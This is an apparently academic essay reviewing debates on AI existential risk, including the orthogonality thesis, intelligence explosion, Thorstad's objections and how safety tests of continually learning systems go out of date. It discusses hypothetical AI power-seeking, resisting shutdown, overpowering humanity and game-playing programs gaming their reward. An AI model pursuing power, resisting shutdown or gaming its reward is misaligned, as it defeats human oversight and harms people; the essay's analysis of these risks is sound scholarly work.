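The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A *final* goal is one that a mind pursues for its own sake, while an *instrumental* goal is a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything, including us, into paperclips.

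Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true in a different sense of "intelligence". The first is about *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

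Müller and Cannon take the general sense from Bostrom and cite Legg and Hutter for the instrumental one. Both definitions rank minds by performance, so the distinction between the two senses differs from the one between performance and learning.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this was pointless, so a mind that reasons much better than we do could presumably reconsider its goals too.

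If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, because it considers only moves on a board. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that controlling more of the world would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to take this wider view would have something close to general intelligence. They see no reason why it wouldn't also consider whether anything matters more than winning at Go.

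They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds ways to carry out orders, while the general keeps working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

### Can one sense support both premises?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. A mind deciding whether to change its goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and its current goal is the standard it has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would pick the goal that leads to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its current one.

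There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser, along with every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser switches, the other AI will give it 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because switching leads to more paperclips than refusing.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, explains that such cases refute only a strong version of the thesis, the claim that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in *any* environment. The weak version claims only that each combination is possible in at least one environment. The argument that AI is dangerous requires only that a machine we might actually build could have one of many harmful goals, which is a weaker claim than the strong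 version.

Müller and Cannon's example of a general seems to support Häggström. The general repeatedly redefines the problem, but always in order to win the war. An agent can take a wider view of how to reach a goal without giving up the goal.

Critics made a similar point when Müller and Cannon invited comments on the paper online. One asked readers to imagine being trapped in a simulation full of unconscious characters. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone in the real world goes free, and if black wins, they are tortured forever. A person playing white would understand the idea that winning fairly is more honourable than bribery, and would still bribe black if that helped.

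Müller and Cannon replied that, as they interpret the orthogonality thesis, a machine can't even *consider* such ideas. A critic answered that the machine can consider anything, but needn't be moved by it. I think the critic is right, because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals a mind can have, not which thoughts. Müller and Cannon did accept a different correction, that many people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would. This changes the structure of the argument.

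Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* draws the same distinction between understanding and motivation. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and have no desire to act on them.

### What if intelligent minds discover what is right?

Häggström admits that his reply could fail if three things are true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and any mind that knows them will act on them. A paperclip maximiser might then stop on its own. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that such facts exist. Only 41% leaned towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate people.

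Dung argues that even the second view offers little protection. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Philosophers who hold this view would say the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That may be the right description, but it doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

Objective morality might not favour our survival either. Häggström mentions the possibility that only pleasure matters, in which case a moral superintelligence might replace us with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

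*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals for a different reason. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. But those values can be bad for others, as a tiger's are for deer. Developers can also choose what to reward a machine for. Dung points out that game-playing programs become very good at collecting whatever reward they are given, even if that means circling forever. It is still unclear whether a machine could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward.

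So one sense of "intelligence" can support both premises, if it means the ability to reach goals across a wide range of domains. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out a version of the argument that barely relies on the word. In this version, training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goals, power helps with most goals, and a system with superhuman capabilities that seeks power could be catastrophic. Müller and Cannon are right that superhuman game-playing programs don't show that such a system will exist. Proponents of the argument still have to show that a machine could have both this wide-ranging ability and a lasting harmful goal.

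### How close together are different abilities?

A machine that is harmless today might become dangerous with only a little practice. Someone might propose making AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. A common reply is that this is like building a system that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Steering, braking and watching the road are the same in both, so a system that can drive any blue car can already drive red ones. Its designers would have to add something to stop it from driving red cars, and if that part failed, the system would drive them.

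Some people expected that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best Go players, but AlphaGo did it with hardly any other abilities. It couldn't have phoned its opponent at night to disrupt their sleep, although this might have helped it win. A general learner with the same goal could find out that its opponent was human, that humans need sleep, and that phone calls wake them up.

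Most cases that matter for safety are less clear. A system that designs excellent machinery might be bad at manipulating people, or it might quickly learn how. A system that only makes plans for humans to carry out might need few changes to carry them out itself.

One argument that abilities are close together is that we tend to overlook what they share. Sailing a ship and forging a sword rely on the same parts of the brain to correct movements as they happen, though an ancient Greek would have thought them quite different skills. If learning more about the brain keeps revealing connections like this, we should expect more of them. But we can also make the opposite mistake, as with Go, which seemed to need general intelligence and turned out not to.

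Experiments could help settle this. Researchers could train one system to find and repair flaws in software, then measure how much practice it needs to learn to exploit them, compared with a similar system that had never learned to repair anything. If the system without repair training needs 1,000 hours and the one with it needs 10, the two skills overlap almost entirely, like driving blue and red cars. If the one with repair training needs 990, the skills have little in common, like playing Go and making phone calls.

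The researchers would have to control the training data, because most language models have already been trained on text about both skills. They should also repeat the experiment with larger systems, since abilities that are far apart in a small system may be close together in a large one. The results so far are mixed. GPT-2 learned several language skills by being trained to predict text, but Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC's puzzles and very badly on its games.

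### When do safety tests go out of date?

If danger depends on performance, the obvious precaution is to test what a system can do before releasing it. Such tests work well for a system that never changes, but their results may soon be out of date if the system keeps learning after release.

Suppose a developer won't release any system that succeeds at more than 50% of attempts to break into a bank's computers. X, the learner that starts at 90%, fails the test immediately. Y starts at 20% and passes, but it gains 10 points an hour, so with practice it will cross the limit after three hours. The time a test result stays valid is the safety margin divided by the speed of learning:

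(50 − 20) ÷ 10 = 3 hours

A weekly test would be far too late. The calculation also assumes that Y doesn't speed up.

Testing only the ability to learn would be no safer. Chollet's formula, with the pass mark set at 50%, would give X a score of zero on the most dangerous task it can do, because X already passes that task.

Since a model can learn from its own notes, testers should give it the harness, tools and notes it will have in use, and test it again after it has been working for a while. Testing is harder when there are many copies of the model. If 1,000 copies can share what they learn, they could gather in an hour the experience that one copy would need six weeks to get.

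A developer could erase the notes, limit what the system can practise on, or watch for new abilities while people use it. But the first two would also remove much of the benefit of a learner like Sutskever's, which is supposed to pick up each job by doing it.

Häggström argues that a machine would rarely *choose* to change its final goal, but further training might change it by accident, just as it can damage a model's existing knowledge, so a system with acceptable goals at release might not keep them.

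The uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence also mean that testers can't use one ability as a guide to another. A system that can't count the chairs in a photograph might still be good at breaking into computers, so a safety test should measure the dangerous ability directly.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines until they far surpassed human intelligence. In 2017, two years before he published his definition based on learning, Chollet argued in an essay that this was impossible. He thought that intelligence depended on a mind's body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone would have only a limited effect. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that exceptionally clever people don't take over the world,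 and that it takes a whole civilisation to design an AI.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that every mind needs some experience of its situation. But needing *some* doesn't mean needing a lot. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives this probability of heads on the next toss:

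(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

The flexible rule's estimate of the chance of heads is 1/2 before the first toss and 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A fixed estimate of 73% would do slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias, but it would be useless on most others. After a couple of hundred tosses of any biased coin, the flexible rule does nearly as well as a fixed estimate that matches the coin's bias. A person is more general still, because they would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails.

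Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days, it surpassed everything people had learned about Go over many centuries. He also thinks exceptional people tell us little about the limits of intelligence, because human brains are so similar. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon.

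The comparison with Go is imperfect because AlphaGo Zero could practise in an exact simulation of the game, whose rules are easy to program. Nobody can simulate millions of clinical trials in three days as accurately. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger for skills that need slow feedback from the world, and Yudkowsky's is stronger for skills that a machine can practise and check by itself, such as mathematics and programming. AI design involves both kinds of skill, since much of it is programming but large experiments take time.

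Yudkowsky suggests imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still fit fifty years of progress into one.

### Thorstad's objections about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to assume that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He objects to the idea that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold before the end of the eighteenth month. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt:

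- **Good ideas become harder to find.** American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can never run more than ten times faster.
- **Physical resources run out.** Chips can take only so much energy before they overheat, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
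- **More computing brings smaller gains in ability.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent.

Harder problems don't always slow progress down, because better machines can also do more research. Suppose each improvement takes 20% more work than the last. If each one makes the machines 30% more productive, the next improvement takes about 8% less time (1.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.92). If each makes them only 10% more productive, the next takes about 9% more time. Thorstad's evidence shows that the work gets harder, but we also need to know how much the machines' productivity increases. He reasonably replies that anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that productivity will keep growing faster than the work required through many rounds of improvement.

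The last objection depends on how we measure intelligence. Thorstad cites research in which exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in several areas, including chess ratings. But each extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. Linear growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds, and neither the rating nor the odds is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

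Other definitions also limit how much measured intelligence can grow. On Legg and Hutter's scale, no machine can score higher than AIXI, so a machine's score must eventually level off even if its power over the world keeps increasing. Thorstad suggests Chollet's learning measure as one way to quantify intelligence. If we simplify that measure to the number of examples a learner needs, going from 1,000 examples to one is a thousandfold improvement and leaves almost no room for more. A claim that machines will become "a thousand times more intelligent" therefore means little until someone specifies the scale.

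### Does the danger depend on an explosion?

Some arguments for existential risk don't require an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes them but says they face three difficulties. Slower progress gives people time to react and rival projects time to catch up, so it is harder for one system to take control. If the machines are less powerful, proponents have to explain how such machines could cause a catastrophe. And if the danger is far in the future, there may be less reason to act now. The first two difficulties remain, but the third looks smaller than it did in 2024, given how much AI can already do in mathematics and programming.

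Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being superintelligent, if it were better than us in some strategically important areas. Thorstad mentions an argument by Joe Carlsmith that relies on abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. None of these requires a machine to be good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry or folding laundry. But Thorstad warns that extinction is very hard to bring about. He cites the view that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe.

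AI well short of superintelligence could cause lesser disasters. Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, still say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design it or use it badly. Such AI needn't be better than humans at anything. Suppose a mediocre hacking program has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking into a particular power company's network. If 10,000 copies each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed would be more than 99.99%.
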